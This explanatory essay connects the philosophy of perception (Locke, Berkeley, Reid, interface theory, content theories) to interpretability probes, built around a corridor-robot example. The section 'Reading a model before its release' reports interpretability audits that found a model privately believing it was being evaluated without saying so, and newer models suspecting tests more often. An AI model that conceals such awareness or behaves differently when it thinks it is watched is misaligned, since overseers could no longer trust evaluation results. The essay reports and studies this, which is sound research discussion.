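# Perception, machine sensors and whether AI representations of the world can be checked against reality

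## The chain from world to sensor to internal state to readout

An animal or a machine learns about its surroundings only through signals: light on a retina, charge on a camera chip, echoes, or text that somebody typed. A brain or a computer program turns those signals into internal states, some of which seem to stand for things outside, such as the distance to a wall. A state that stands for something, and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, is called a representation. Philosophers have long asked how a perceiver could check its representations against the world when every check arrives through the same senses. This has recently become an engineering problem too, because researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI systems, can look directly at a machine's internal states and need to know what those states represent.

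A robot drives up and down a corridor. A number in its control program rises as the robot moves forward and falls as it backs up, so the number appears to record the robot's position. What would show that it does? If it does, what would show that the number is correct at this moment?

### Numbers inside a network

Many robots now run on a neural network, a program made of simple units ("neurons") joined by connections. Each unit computes one number from the numbers it receives, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's number affects the next unit's. The units are arranged in layers: the first takes the input, each layer passes its numbers to the next, and the last produces the output, such as a steering command.

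While the network processes an input, the numbers at one layer form a list called the activation vector, or just the activation, at that layer. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a toy network of three neurons whose average activation over many cat-related inputs is something like [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, calls such a state an "internal state", a term that leaves open whether it represents anything.

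Developers set a neural network's weights through training rather than by hand. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, explains that developers strengthen a network's connections when it gets an answer right and weaken them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over. In an ordinary program, an engineer creates a variable, names it "position" and fills it from a known source. The numbers in a trained network have no such names, so if one of them tracks the robot's position, someone has to discover that afterwards, and could be mistaken.

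A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains that the model splits a user's words into chunks called tokens and converts them to numbers, which pass through the network's layers until the last layer produces a new token. The model repeats this cycle to produce sentences.

### The chain, and the branch that leaves it

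*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the path from world to behaviour as a series of functions. An observation function turns the state of the world into the network's input, the early layers turn that input into an internal state, and the later layers turn the internal state into an output. A researcher reads the internal state with a tool that is separate from the later layers.

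```
world --(observation function)--> input --> internal state --> output


|


+--> readout
```

One example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the observation function is the camera, the input is an image, and the output drives the motors. The readout is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan, and a researcher recovers that position from the network's activations.

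The observation function is much stranger for a language model. Li and colleagues discuss an older network that Alec Radford and others trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the review. Here the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, and the observation function is the process by which people write reviews and someone collects them. Neither the world nor the observation function has a usable mathematical description, but the chain still holds because all the network's information about the reviewers came through their reviews.

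Current robots fit the same scheme. In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a robot's control network takes in a camera image, data on the robot's body and an instruction in words, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The researchers read the network's internal activations with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from internal states, and use it to monitor the robot while it works.

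The internal state can depend on past inputs as well as the present one. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated drone whose network computes each new state from its previous state and the latest observation, which lets it carry traffic information across gaps in the data. Such a state can also hold information that no sensor measures directly. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find their way through simulated houses by sensing only their own motion. The agents had no collision sensor, but a simple classifier given only an agent's memory could tell with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. The motion readings contained this information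 because a forward step that produces an odd displacement has probably met a wall.

### Two checks

Researchers can compare the internal state with the world, checking whether the number that seems to stand for position matches where the robot is. They can also compare the readout with the internal state, checking whether the tool's output accurately reflects what the network holds. Comparing the readout directly with the world can't replace these two checks, because a mismatch does not show which link failed, and a match can result from two errors that cancel.

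Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a similar distinction for networks that scientists use to study nature. They separate the link between a model and the phenomenon from the link between an explanation and the model, and argue that a better score on one never makes up for a gap in the other. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Their first link concerns a model's predictions, however, and good predictions do not guarantee that any internal state matches the world. Li and colleagues mention a program that correctly predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, but it would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game.

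On the second link, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common overreach, in which researchers show that a probe predicts a label and then claim that the model has the concept.

Both checks appear in an experiment from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, had to move through grids of walls and open floor towards a goal. The prompt spelled out the entire grid, so the observation function lost nothing. A probe then decoded the grid from the model's activations, cell by cell, and got around 70% of the cells right. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate internal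 map, while the model was still heading for the goal.

That may well be so, but the decoded map is a readout. Where it differs from the real grid, either the model's state is wrong or the probe has misread it, and the 57.9% figure does not distinguish between the two. Arghal and colleagues also found that in most conditions the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (84.1% against 77.3% on 11 by 11 grids), which is hard to reconcile with the model having acted on exactly the decoded map. They attribute this to the probe having to name one cell for the agent and another for the goal when the underlying information is blurred. When they allowed several candidate cells, the decoded grid fitted the moves better than the real one did, though a more lenient test would raise the fit in any case. In preliminary trials, they also edited activations one layer at a time at the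 places in the prompt where the probe had been reading, and the model's moves did not change.

### A robot in a corridor

A much smaller system makes it possible to see every link at once. A robot stands at position *p*, measured in metres from one end of a 10-metre corridor. It has a single light sensor, and there is a lamp that may be on or off. Write *b* = 1 if the lamp is on and *b* = 0 if it is off. The sensor reading is

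*x* = 2*p* + 3*b*

so the light grows by two units with every metre, and the lamp adds three units wherever the robot stands. The engineers trained the robot only with the lamp off. Under that condition *x* is just 2*p*, and halving the reading gives the position exactly. The network learned to do this. Its internal state is

*z* = *x*/2

Then somebody switches on the lamp.

| Position *p* (metres) | Lamp | Sensor reading *x* | Internal state *z* | *z* minus *p* |
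|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | off | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 5.5 | off | 11 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 4 | on | 11 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | on | 21 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The sensor gives 11 and the internal state is 5.5 both at 4 metres with the lamp on and at 5.5 metres with the lamp off. No computation on that one reading could distinguish the two situations. The same is true of every reading from 3 to 20. Readings outside that range are unambiguous. For example, a reading of 21 is impossible with the lamp off, and the network's resulting state of 10.5 lies beyond the end of the corridor.

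Roboticists call this problem perceptual aliasing. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) defines it as a situation where an agent cannot always act correctly on the basis of what it perceives, and describes two early remedies, avoiding ambiguous situations or adding a short-term memory. The problem still affects real vehicles. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) describes how similar-looking images from different places can lead a localisation system to a plausible position in the wrong part of the map. Its remedy is also a kind of memory, in which the system searches only among places consistent with where it has just been. If the corridor robot had a record of being at 3.9 metres a moment ago, it could treat a sudden jump to 5.5 as suspect. It keeps no such record, so *z* depends on *x* alone.

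So is *z* wrong about position, or right about the light?

One view is that *z* stands for position. Training rewarded the network for getting position right, and *z* was correct all along the corridor. With the lamp on, the robot is at 4 metres but *z* is 5.5, so on this view *z* misrepresents the position by 1.5 metres. Another view is that *z* stands for the light at the sensor. It was half the sensor reading throughout training and still is with the lamp on, so on this view the state contains no error, and the mistake belongs to whoever labelled it "position". Philosophers call the first candidate distal (the thing out in the world) and the second proximal (the signal at the sensor). With the lamp off, position and light always varied together, so the training record fits both views equally well. Theories of content, which try to say what makes a state about one thing rather than another,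 disagree over what should decide between the two views.

More of the usual data would not help much. Baker and colleagues consider a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to call this a misrepresentation, but the person's internal states carry as much information about where things are as they did before, so a measure of correlation would not reveal it. The same is true of the robot. If the lamp stays on, *z* equals *p* + 1.5, which correlates with the robot's position in the corridor as closely as before. Calling the extra 1.5 an error assumes that *z* was supposed to equal *p*.

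A readout can also mislead an inspector about the internal state. Suppose an engineer attaches a display that prints *z* under the heading "position". It prints 5.5, the number the network holds, but the heading assumes that *z* represents position, which is still in question. Now suppose another engineer calibrated the display with the lamp on, so that it subtracts 1.5 before printing. With the robot at 4 metres and the lamp on, the display prints 4.0, and a tape measure confirms it. An inspector who compared only the display with the tape would pass this robot, even though the network still holds 5.5 and uses that number in its later computations.

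### Reading a model before its release

AI companies already use readings of a system's internal states to judge what it takes to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool, called an activation verbaliser, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal states in words. The paper reports that the tool found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

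A model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one, and this concern has grown. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, released in November 2026, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company counts interpretability research as one source of evidence on the question.

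In further tests for the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared transcripts from evaluations with transcripts from ordinary use, rewrote prompts to make them more realistic, and pushed the model's internal states towards and away from awareness of a test. The readings moved as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these results show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and ordinary use, but they deny that this makes it a belief about being tested. A state that tracked artificial wording, or the typical layout of a benchmark, would have moved the same way in these tests.

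As in the corridor example, the state has two possible readings. It may track whether the situation is a test, which corresponds to position, or only whether the prompt looks artificial, which corresponds to light. If it tracks only the prompt's appearance, a well-disguised test will not activate it, but an oddly formatted request from a real customer will. In that case, an auditor could not treat an inactive state during a well-disguised test as evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

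## Can a perceiver compare its representations with the world?

When the lamp is on, the corridor robot's internal state is off by 1.5 metres, and the robot has no way to tell. According to an old argument in philosophy, no perceiver can check any of its representations against the world under any conditions.

The argument starts from indirect realism, the theory of perception that a world exists outside the mind but a perceiver is aware of it only through inner items. Philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries called these items ideas, and later philosophers called them sense data. On this view, someone looking at a rose is directly aware of something red and rounded in the mind, and the rose is whatever caused it. The rival theory, direct realism, holds that the person is aware of the rose itself.

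### The argument from access

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A perceiver is immediately aware only of its own ideas.
2. To find out whether an idea is like the thing it stands for, a perceiver must compare the two, and so must be immediately aware of both.
3. The thing an idea stands for, such as a rose, is not itself an idea.
4. Therefore no perceiver can find out whether its ideas are like the things they stand for.

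The demand for a side-by-side comparison is too strong as it stands. A collector who owns one coin from a die knows roughly what other coins from that die look like without having seen them. If people can infer that things are alike, defenders of the argument have to show that people cannot infer what the world is like from their ideas.

Derek Brookes, in his introduction to Thomas Reid's *Inquiry* (1997), explains why David Hume and Reid, two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, thought that several arguments for trusting the senses fail. One argument infers the causes of our sensations from the sensations themselves, using Newton's rule that like effects have like causes. But the sensation of touching a table is nothing like a table, and Reid agreed with Hume that our sensations could have been exactly as they are if no physical object had ever existed. Another argument appeals to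 the good record of the senses. To establish that record, a person must have noticed many occasions when a feeling of hardness went with a hard object, and noticing the hard object already relied on the senses. Descartes tried to prove that a good God would not give people deceptive faculties, but his proof relies on reasoning, and nobody has first shown that reasoning is reliable.

If all of this is right, the weight falls on the claim that perceivers are immediately aware only of ideas.

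### Which ideas resemble their causes?

John Locke accepted that claim. Writing in 1690, he held that the mind perceives only its own ideas, and he asked how it could then know that they agree with things. The better-known part of his answer divides the qualities of objects into two groups. Our ideas of primary qualities, which are solidity, size, shape, motion and number, resemble something in the object. Our ideas of colour, taste, smell, sound and warmth do not. They are produced in us by powers of the object that Locke called secondary qualities, which come from the arrangement and motion of its small parts.

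He had several arguments for drawing the line there. However often you split a grain of wheat, each piece still has some size and shape. A fire that warms us at a distance hurts us close up, and since nobody thinks the pain is in the fire, he saw no reason to think the warmth is. The same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other, which could not happen if cold and warmth as we feel them were in the water. But a ball never feels round to one hand and square to the other.

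Locke's direct reply to the question about agreement is less well known. He argued that the mind cannot make up a simple idea such as white or bitter, so the idea must come from things acting on the mind. The idea of white corresponds to whatever power in objects regularly produces it, and Locke thought this was all the agreement we need. The idea does not have to resemble the power. Similarly, the height of a thermometer's column looks nothing like heat, but it is a good guide to temperature because the two rise and fall together.

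This makes it very hard for simple ideas to be wrong. If a state is correct whenever it corresponds to its regular cause, then the robot's 5.5 is correct too, since it still corresponds to a light reading of 11, as it always did. Locke thought the risk of error lay in our ideas of substances. The idea of gold, for instance, combines yellow, heavy, malleable and fusible, and an idea of this kind can combine features that don't occur together in anything real. He recommended building ideas of substances only from features that we have found together in experience.

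George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), denied that any idea resembles a thing outside the mind. "An idea can be like nothing but an idea," he wrote. He argued that if we can perceive the outside originals that our ideas are supposed to copy, then those originals are themselves ideas, since ideas are what we perceive. If we can't perceive them, then Locke's view implies that a colour is like something invisible. Berkeley applied this argument to shape and motion as well as to colour, and added that he could not imagine a moving body without giving it some colour or other sensible quality.

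Berkeley also applied Locke's basin-of-water argument to shape and size. An object looks different in size and shape from different places, so if varying appearances show that warmth is only in the mind, they show the same of shape and size. He acknowledged that this argument shows only that we do not know by sense which shape or colour is the true one, not that the object has none. That conclusion is the access problem. His bolder conclusion, that no objects exist outside minds, needs the principle that only ideas can be like ideas.

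The principle is convincing for likeness of look or feel, but much less convincing if a shared pattern counts as likeness. The numbers in a tide table don't look or feel like the sea, but they rise and fall as it does. Many present-day theories of representation use this sort of match, called structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things. Berkeley might have objected that numbers depend on the mind as well, since he pointed out that the same length is one, three or thirty-six depending on whether we count in yards, feet or inches. But if one corridor is twice as long as another, it is twice as long in every unit. Accuracy doesn't require likeness of look or feel either, since the robot's number has no length and can still be wrong by a metre and a half.

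Thomas Reid rejected the assumption that we perceive only what is in our own minds. He had once accepted Berkeley's whole system, but Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) used the same starting point to argue that we have no good reason to believe in minds or bodies. Reid could find no fault in the reasoning, so he re-examined the premises. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), he recalled his surprise at finding that everything depended on this one hypothesis, for which he could find no solid proof. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he observed that all languages distinguish three things in perception: the mind, its act of perceiving and the object it perceives. Philosophers had added a fourth, the idea, to explain the other three. *Scottish School of Common Sense* summarizes the difference by saying that Berkeley gave up matter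 but kept minds and ideas, while Reid gave up only ideas.

Reid did not claim that sensations resemble objects. He wrote that someone smelling a rose for the first time would find no similarity between the smell and the rose, and could not even tell whether the cause of the smell was near or far. Reid did not see this as a problem for perception, because the person perceives the rose, and the smell is a feeling they have in perceiving it.

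Reid thought Hume had given the best argument for the view that we perceive ideas in the mind. Hume argued that the table we see gets smaller as we walk away while the real table does not change, so what we see must be an image in the mind. Reid replied that Hume had confused real size, which is measured in feet and inches, with apparent size, which is the angle an object takes up at the eye. A table 1.5 metres wide takes up about 41 degrees at a distance of 2 metres and about 21 degrees at 4 metres. A real table of constant size has to look smaller as we move away, so its shrinking appearance is no evidence that we are seeing something else.

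*Reid's response to Hume's perceptual relativity argument* accepts that Reid showed we have reason to think that external objects cause our perceptions. But it argues that his reply to Hume fails for the smallest visible points, and that Hume's account of colour undermines the case for direct perception. The difficulty about colour is serious because we see where a table ends by a difference in colour. If the colour is only in us, a direct realist has to explain how the outline it marks can belong to the table.

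### The viewer inside the head

Ideas also raise the question of who looks at them. Suppose that seeing a tree means having a picture of the tree in the head. Something in there, traditionally called a homunculus, or little man, then has to see the picture. If seeing always requires an inner picture, the homunculus needs a picture in its own head and a smaller viewer to look at that one, and so on without end, and no step explains seeing.

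Explanations of perception can easily assume a viewer inside the brain. In one illusion, two squares on a drawn chessboard are the same grey, but the one in a drawn shadow looks lighter. People often explain that the brain corrects the colours before we see them, which supposes a corrected picture and someone inside to see it. The nervous system has no obvious place for such a viewer. The retina compresses the pattern of light before passing it on, the first visual area of the brain processes it further, and later areas work on the results.

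An indirect realist can stop the regress after one step by saying that we are aware of ideas directly. This is a fair reply, but it admits that direct awareness is possible, so the indirect realist needs a reason why we could not be directly aware of a rose. The usual reason given is hallucination. A person who hallucinates a red elephant seems to be aware of something red. There is no elephant in the room, so the red thing must be in the mind. If ordinary seeing feels just the same, perhaps its object is in the mind too.

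*You See The Territory or Nothing at All*, an essay on the philosophy of perception, gives the direct realist's answer. It argues that experience is the means by which we are aware of things, and that indirect realists mistake it for the thing we are aware of. On this view, a person who hallucinates an elephant has an experience but does not perceive anything. The essay also argues that the dispute is mostly about the word "perceive", since both sides agree about the elephant and the experience. A commenter disagrees, arguing that the theories describe different structures, one with two stages and one with three, and that brain scanners could show which is right.

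The corridor robot is a good test of that disagreement because its wiring is fully known. Light reaches the sensor, the network computes *z*, and the later layers multiply *z* by weights and add the results to produce a motor command. So there is an intermediate stage, as the commenter expects, but no part of the robot views *z*, and *z* guides the wheels without a viewer. (An activation verbaliser does read a model's internal states, but it is a second model added by researchers.) Even with a complete wiring diagram, we could not determine whether we should say that the robot perceives *z* or that it perceives the corridor by means of *z*. The second description seems better because it matches what *z* does and gives no one a reason to look for a viewer.

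If direct realism is true, the first premise of the argument from access is false, but that does not give the robot a way to check itself. A reading of 11 still fits two positions, whatever the robot is aware of, so a perceiver has the same problem even if it perceives the world through its representations rather than perceiving the representations themselves.

### An observer outside the robot

The argument from access was about a perceiver who has only its own representations and so cannot compare them with the world. An engineer standing in a corridor with a tape measure and a printout from the network can make that comparison. If the engineer measures 4 metres and the printout gives 5.5, the engineer can subtract one from the other. Locke and Reid wrote about minds whose representations nobody else could inspect.

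The engineer needs a rule for when *z* counts as accurate, such as "when it equals the distance in metres from the end wall", but *z* does not need to look like a corridor. The measurements do not supply that rule, because the same printout shows no error if the engineer takes *z* to stand for half the light reading.

The observer's advantage over the perceiver depends on the case. When Wijmans and colleagues tested whether their blind agents' memories recorded collisions, they could look up the right answer because the program simulating the house kept track of every collision. For a robot vacuum cleaner in a real living room, somebody has to measure where the robot is. With the network that learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, the researchers had hardly any advantage over the network, because they knew about the reviewers' feelings mainly from what the reviewers wrote.

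The sceptic will point out that the engineer also relies on perception, both to see the tape measure and to read the network's state on a screen. The argument from access therefore applies to the engineer as well as the robot, and a second engineer brought in to check the first would face the same problem.

This is true, but it matters less than it seems to. As Brookes notes in connection with Reid, perception can support its own reliability only from within. But that support can fail to appear. The tape agrees with *z* when the lamp is off but not when it is on, because the lamp changes the light and doesn't affect the tape. The engineer has therefore learned something about the robot that the robot could not have learned from the same light reading.

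The engineer cannot detect an error that affects everything in use at once. If the corridor and the tape both stretched by a tenth overnight, the tape would give the same figures in the morning. The philosophical argument does not rule out a larger version of this problem, in which every instrument and every observer goes wrong together.

Reid answered that all our faculties are in the same position. A philosopher who refuses to trust the senses without proof is already trusting reason without proof, and Reid saw no grounds for favouring reason. A philosopher could consistently trust neither, but Reid asked why we should reason at all if there is no truth in human faculties. His argument does not prove that the senses are reliable, but it shows that the doubt extends well beyond them and gives an engineer no particular reason to distrust a tape measure.

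### Where the comparison with machine learning breaks down

So far the robot has stood still and taken one reading, which real perceivers rarely do. Romain Brette, a neuroscientist, argues in *The machine learning analogy of perception* that researchers often misconceive perception because they model it on machine learning. In the standard set-up, a program learns to match images with labels, such as "face" or "car", that somebody has given them. Neuroscientists then ask how neurons learn the same sort of mapping, and many conclude that the brain must estimate the most probable category for each image.

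Brette finds three differences between this set-up and an animal's perception. First, the images in the collection are independent of one another, whereas an animal receives a continuous flow of signals that changes in lawful ways, because the objects around it are solid and obey physics. Second, the program is given its data, but an animal largely produces its own by moving its eyes, head and body. Third, someone outside the program has chosen the labels, and nobody does this for an animal. Brette thinks that saying evolution supplies the categories doesn't help, because it doesn't explain how evolution would do so.

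Brette's alternative is that an animal can find its categories in the way its signals change when it moves. For example, a sound from one side reaches one ear slightly before the other. If the ears are 20 centimetres apart and we ignore the way sound bends around the head, the delay is about 0.59 milliseconds multiplied by the sine of the angle between the source and straight ahead. A source 30 degrees to the right therefore gives a delay of 0.29 milliseconds. The animal has no separate measure of this angle, but it can learn that the delay shrinks as it turns towards the sound and vanishes when it faces it. For Brette, this relation between movement and delay is what the sound's location means to the animal. When a sound is too brief for the animal to turn, the animal infers from the delay how turning would have changed the signals.

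Movement can also distinguish situations that produce the same signal. A source behind the head, at 150 degrees, gives the same delay of 0.29 milliseconds as the one at 30 degrees. If the animal turns 10 degrees to the right, the delay drops to 0.20 milliseconds for the source in front and rises to 0.38 milliseconds for the one behind.

A robot with a memory could do something similar in the corridor. Suppose it gets a reading of 11 and drives forward. Over the next 4.5 metres, its readings rise to 20 in the same way whether it started at 4 metres with the lamp on or at 5.5 metres with the lamp off. A robot that started at 5.5 metres then hits the end wall, but one that started at 4 metres keeps going and gets readings above 20. It learns that the lamp is on and that its earlier position estimates were wrong. It has corrected a representation without an engineer's help, by comparing what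 it expected to sense with what it sensed next.

The robot could do so only because it had the information that the corridor ends at 10 metres. If the lamp were off and the corridor ran from the 1.5-metre mark to the 11.5-metre mark, the robot would get the same readings at every step, so it could not distinguish the two cases by driving up and down. Brette would not see this as a problem. He draws here on the philosophical movement called phenomenology, and on this view what really exists does not matter to an organism if it makes no difference to anything the organism could experience. That is reasonable for an animal looking for food, but less satisfying for an engineer who wants to know which of the two corridors the robot is in and can find out with a tape measure.

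Brette's criticism also fits some machines better than others. It fits a network trained on labelled photographs well. It is less apt for the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, which gathered their own continuous stream of data by moving, and for language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text instead of a label that somebody attached. The part of the criticism that still applies most often is that the standard for success comes from outside the machine. People chose to reward the blind agents for reaching a goal and chose which text the language model should predict.

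### Does selection favour true perception?

Evolution removes animals whose perception serves them badly, though it may not explain where their categories come from. The cognitive scientists Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash argue that selection rewards perception for being useful, and that useful perception need not be true. They therefore reject the common view that our senses must be roughly accurate because an animal that saw the world wrongly would soon be dead. Their interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue, rectangular and in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is none of these things. The icon lets the user work without knowing anything about the circuits.

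They support the theory with models from evolutionary game theory, in which simulated perceivers compete for resources and the more successful ones leave more offspring. One kind of perceiver has signals that track how much of a resource there is, while another has signals that track only how much the resource would benefit it. Under a wide range of conditions, the second kind drives the first to extinction.

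A small example with invented numbers shows why. An animal chooses between two ponds, each equally likely to have any of four depths. It can feed only at middling depths. Later it will also need to hide, and it can hide only in the deeper ponds.

| Depth of pond | Payoff when feeding | Payoff when hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose feeding is all that matters and the animal's eyes can send only two signals. A truthful perceiver sends "shallow" for depths 1 and 2 and "deep" for 3 and 4. The average payoff is 3 under either signal, so the signals don't help the animal choose, and it averages 3. An interface perceiver sends "good" for depths 2 and 3 and "bad" for 1 and 4. It goes hungry only when both ponds are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 4.5. Its descendants displace those of the truthful perceiver, although its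 eyes give the same signal for the shallowest and deepest ponds.

In this example, the result depends on three assumptions. First, the payoff falls again when there is too much of the resource. If deeper were always better, the truthful signals would also be the useful ones. Second, the perceiver has only a few signals. With four, the truthful perceiver could learn which depths are good for feeding and would do as well as its rival, unless the extra signals put it at a disadvantage. Third, the animal uses the pond only for feeding.

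The strongest replies target the last of these assumptions. Berke and colleagues (2022) point out that animals have many goals and that their perception does not change whenever the goal does. A stick looks the same to a person who wants firewood as to one who needs a weapon. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between interface perceivers and truthful ones shrank as the number of independent goals increased.

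In the pond example, once the animal also has to hide, its "good" and "bad" signals don't help it choose a hiding place, because each covers one pond that would hide it and one that would not. Eyes that serve both goals as well as possible have to tell all four depths apart, since no two depths have the same pair of payoffs. The animal was not selected for knowing about depth, but it ends up distinguishing every depth because both payoffs depend on depth.

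Manolo Martínez (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to Martínez, Hoffman's argument works only for perceivers with very little information. When usefulness depends on several facts that reach the animal separately, the best way to work out what is useful is to establish those facts first. For example, the value of a pond may depend on both its depth and the animal's hunger. The eyes have no information about hunger, so they cannot signal the pond's value, and the most useful thing for them to signal is its depth.

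These replies refute the claim that selection generally works against accuracy, but they don't show that it produces full accuracy. An animal could tell the four depths apart using four signals that don't reflect their order, like four unrelated names. It would have all the information about depth without an internal scale running from shallow to deep. Selection also puts no pressure on the animal to represent features of the pond that make no difference to any goal.

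Another objection, which Reid would have recognised, is that Hoffman and colleagues rely on evidence that their own conclusion puts in doubt. Their argument uses evolutionary theory, which scientists learned by observing fossils, finches and other parts of the world, and those observations are suspect if perception does not show us the world as it is. Hoffman and colleagues reply that their conclusion applies to perception but not to mathematics and logic, so the abstract principles of selection can still be relied on. This reply trusts reasoning more than perception, which Reid refused to do.

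Training a neural network resembles selection in this respect, since it keeps whatever internal states help with the task. The corridor robot had one task and always performed it with the lamp off, so half the light reading was as useful as the true position, and training put no pressure on the network to distinguish them. Training with the lamp sometimes on would create that pressure, but a network with only one light reading as input would still be unable to distinguish them, however many goals its engineers gave it.

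## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another

The corridor robot's internal state *z* is 5.5 when it stands at 4 metres with the lamp on. Whether 5.5 is a mistake depends on the content of *z*, meaning what would have to be true for *z* to be correct.

An engineer can decide that a variable in an ordinary program stands for position, much as English speakers have settled that "cat" stands for cats. But the engineer's decision is itself a thought about position, so the variable gets its content from something that already has content, and some states must get theirs in another way. Most theories of how they do so tie a state's content to what it correlates with, what it is for, or a pattern of relations that internal states share with external things.

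### What the state correlates with

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a crude version, in which a state represents that a dog is present if and only if the presence of a dog always causes that state.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the example of an animal that sees a horse in poor light and enters the state that dogs usually cause. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and the animal has made no mistake, even though we would like to say that it mistook a horse for a dog. Any other apparent error would widen what the state represents in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement that joins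 alternatives with "or".

The corridor robot has the same problem. Suppose it stops only at half-metre marks, is equally likely to be at any of the 21 marks, and has the lamp on a tenth of the time. When *z* is 5.5, the robot has a 90% probability of being at 5.5 metres and a 10% probability of being at 4 metres. In an early account by the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state indicates a fact only if the fact is certain given the state, so this state indicates neither position. The robot is certain to be either at 5.5 metres with the lamp off or at 4 metres with the lamp on, but a state with that content could never be wrong.

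Dretske later required only that the state make the fact more likely than it was before (Facchin 2021, *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*). Before anyone looks at *z*, each mark has a probability of about 5%. A value of 5.5 raises the probability of the 5.5-metre mark to 90%, but it also doubles the probability of the 4-metre mark, so by this standard *z* indicates both. Dretske therefore added a condition about what the state is supposed to indicate, which brings in the idea of a function.

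Another response is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions. Horses don't set off the dog state in good light, so on this view it represents dogs. But the good conditions have to be specified without assuming the answer, and calling them "good for recognising dogs" would already settle what the state is about. Suppose we grant that the good conditions for the robot are the ones in training, with the lamp off. That rules out the 4-metre alternative, but *z* still correlates perfectly with both the distal position and the proximal light.

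Choosing the stronger correlation does not help identify what a perceptual state is about. If a system computes a state from its sensor signals alone, those signals fix the state completely, and nothing farther away can correlate with it better. A rule that favoured the strongest correlation would therefore make every perceptual state about the perceiver's own sensors, which is hard to accept for ordinary perception. A person who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which suggests that the perception is about the chair rather than the light reaching the eyes.

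Fodor's own solution is a theory of asymmetric dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* says he first published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Horses set off the dog state only because they can look like dogs. If dogs stopped causing the state, horses would stop too, but if horses stopped causing it, dogs would still cause it. On this theory, the state is about dogs because the horses' effect depends on the dogs' effect and not the other way round.

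When we apply this test to *z*, it again picks out the light, because position affects *z* only through the light. If we cut the wire from the sensor, position no longer affects *z*. But if we light the corridor evenly, so that position no longer affects the light, a change in the light still changes *z*. The robot has exactly one signal for the test to pick out, unlike an animal that can recognise a dog by sight, smell or bark.

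### What the state is for

Biological functions, unlike correlations, set a standard that a part can fail to meet. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Most philosophers who use this idea explain a part's function by its history, as what earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to keep them. Theories that explain content in terms of functions are called teleological theories, or teleosemantics.

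Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He saw that some ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen pose a difficulty for this view. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into low-oxygen mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where the low-oxygen mud is. But perhaps their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they are working properly. Selection favoured magnets that did both, because they indicated the mud by indicating the field.

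Dretske argued in 1986 that a creature can represent the distal thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. Suppose the corridor robot had a counter on its wheels as well as a light sensor. Its state might then be about "this light level or this wheel count" rather than the robot's position. If the robot could keep learning to use new signals, such as echoes and floor markings, no complete list of signals could serve as the content, but all of them would indicate position. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. It would also deny distal content to any perceptual state an animal is born with, and to *z*, which has one fixed source.

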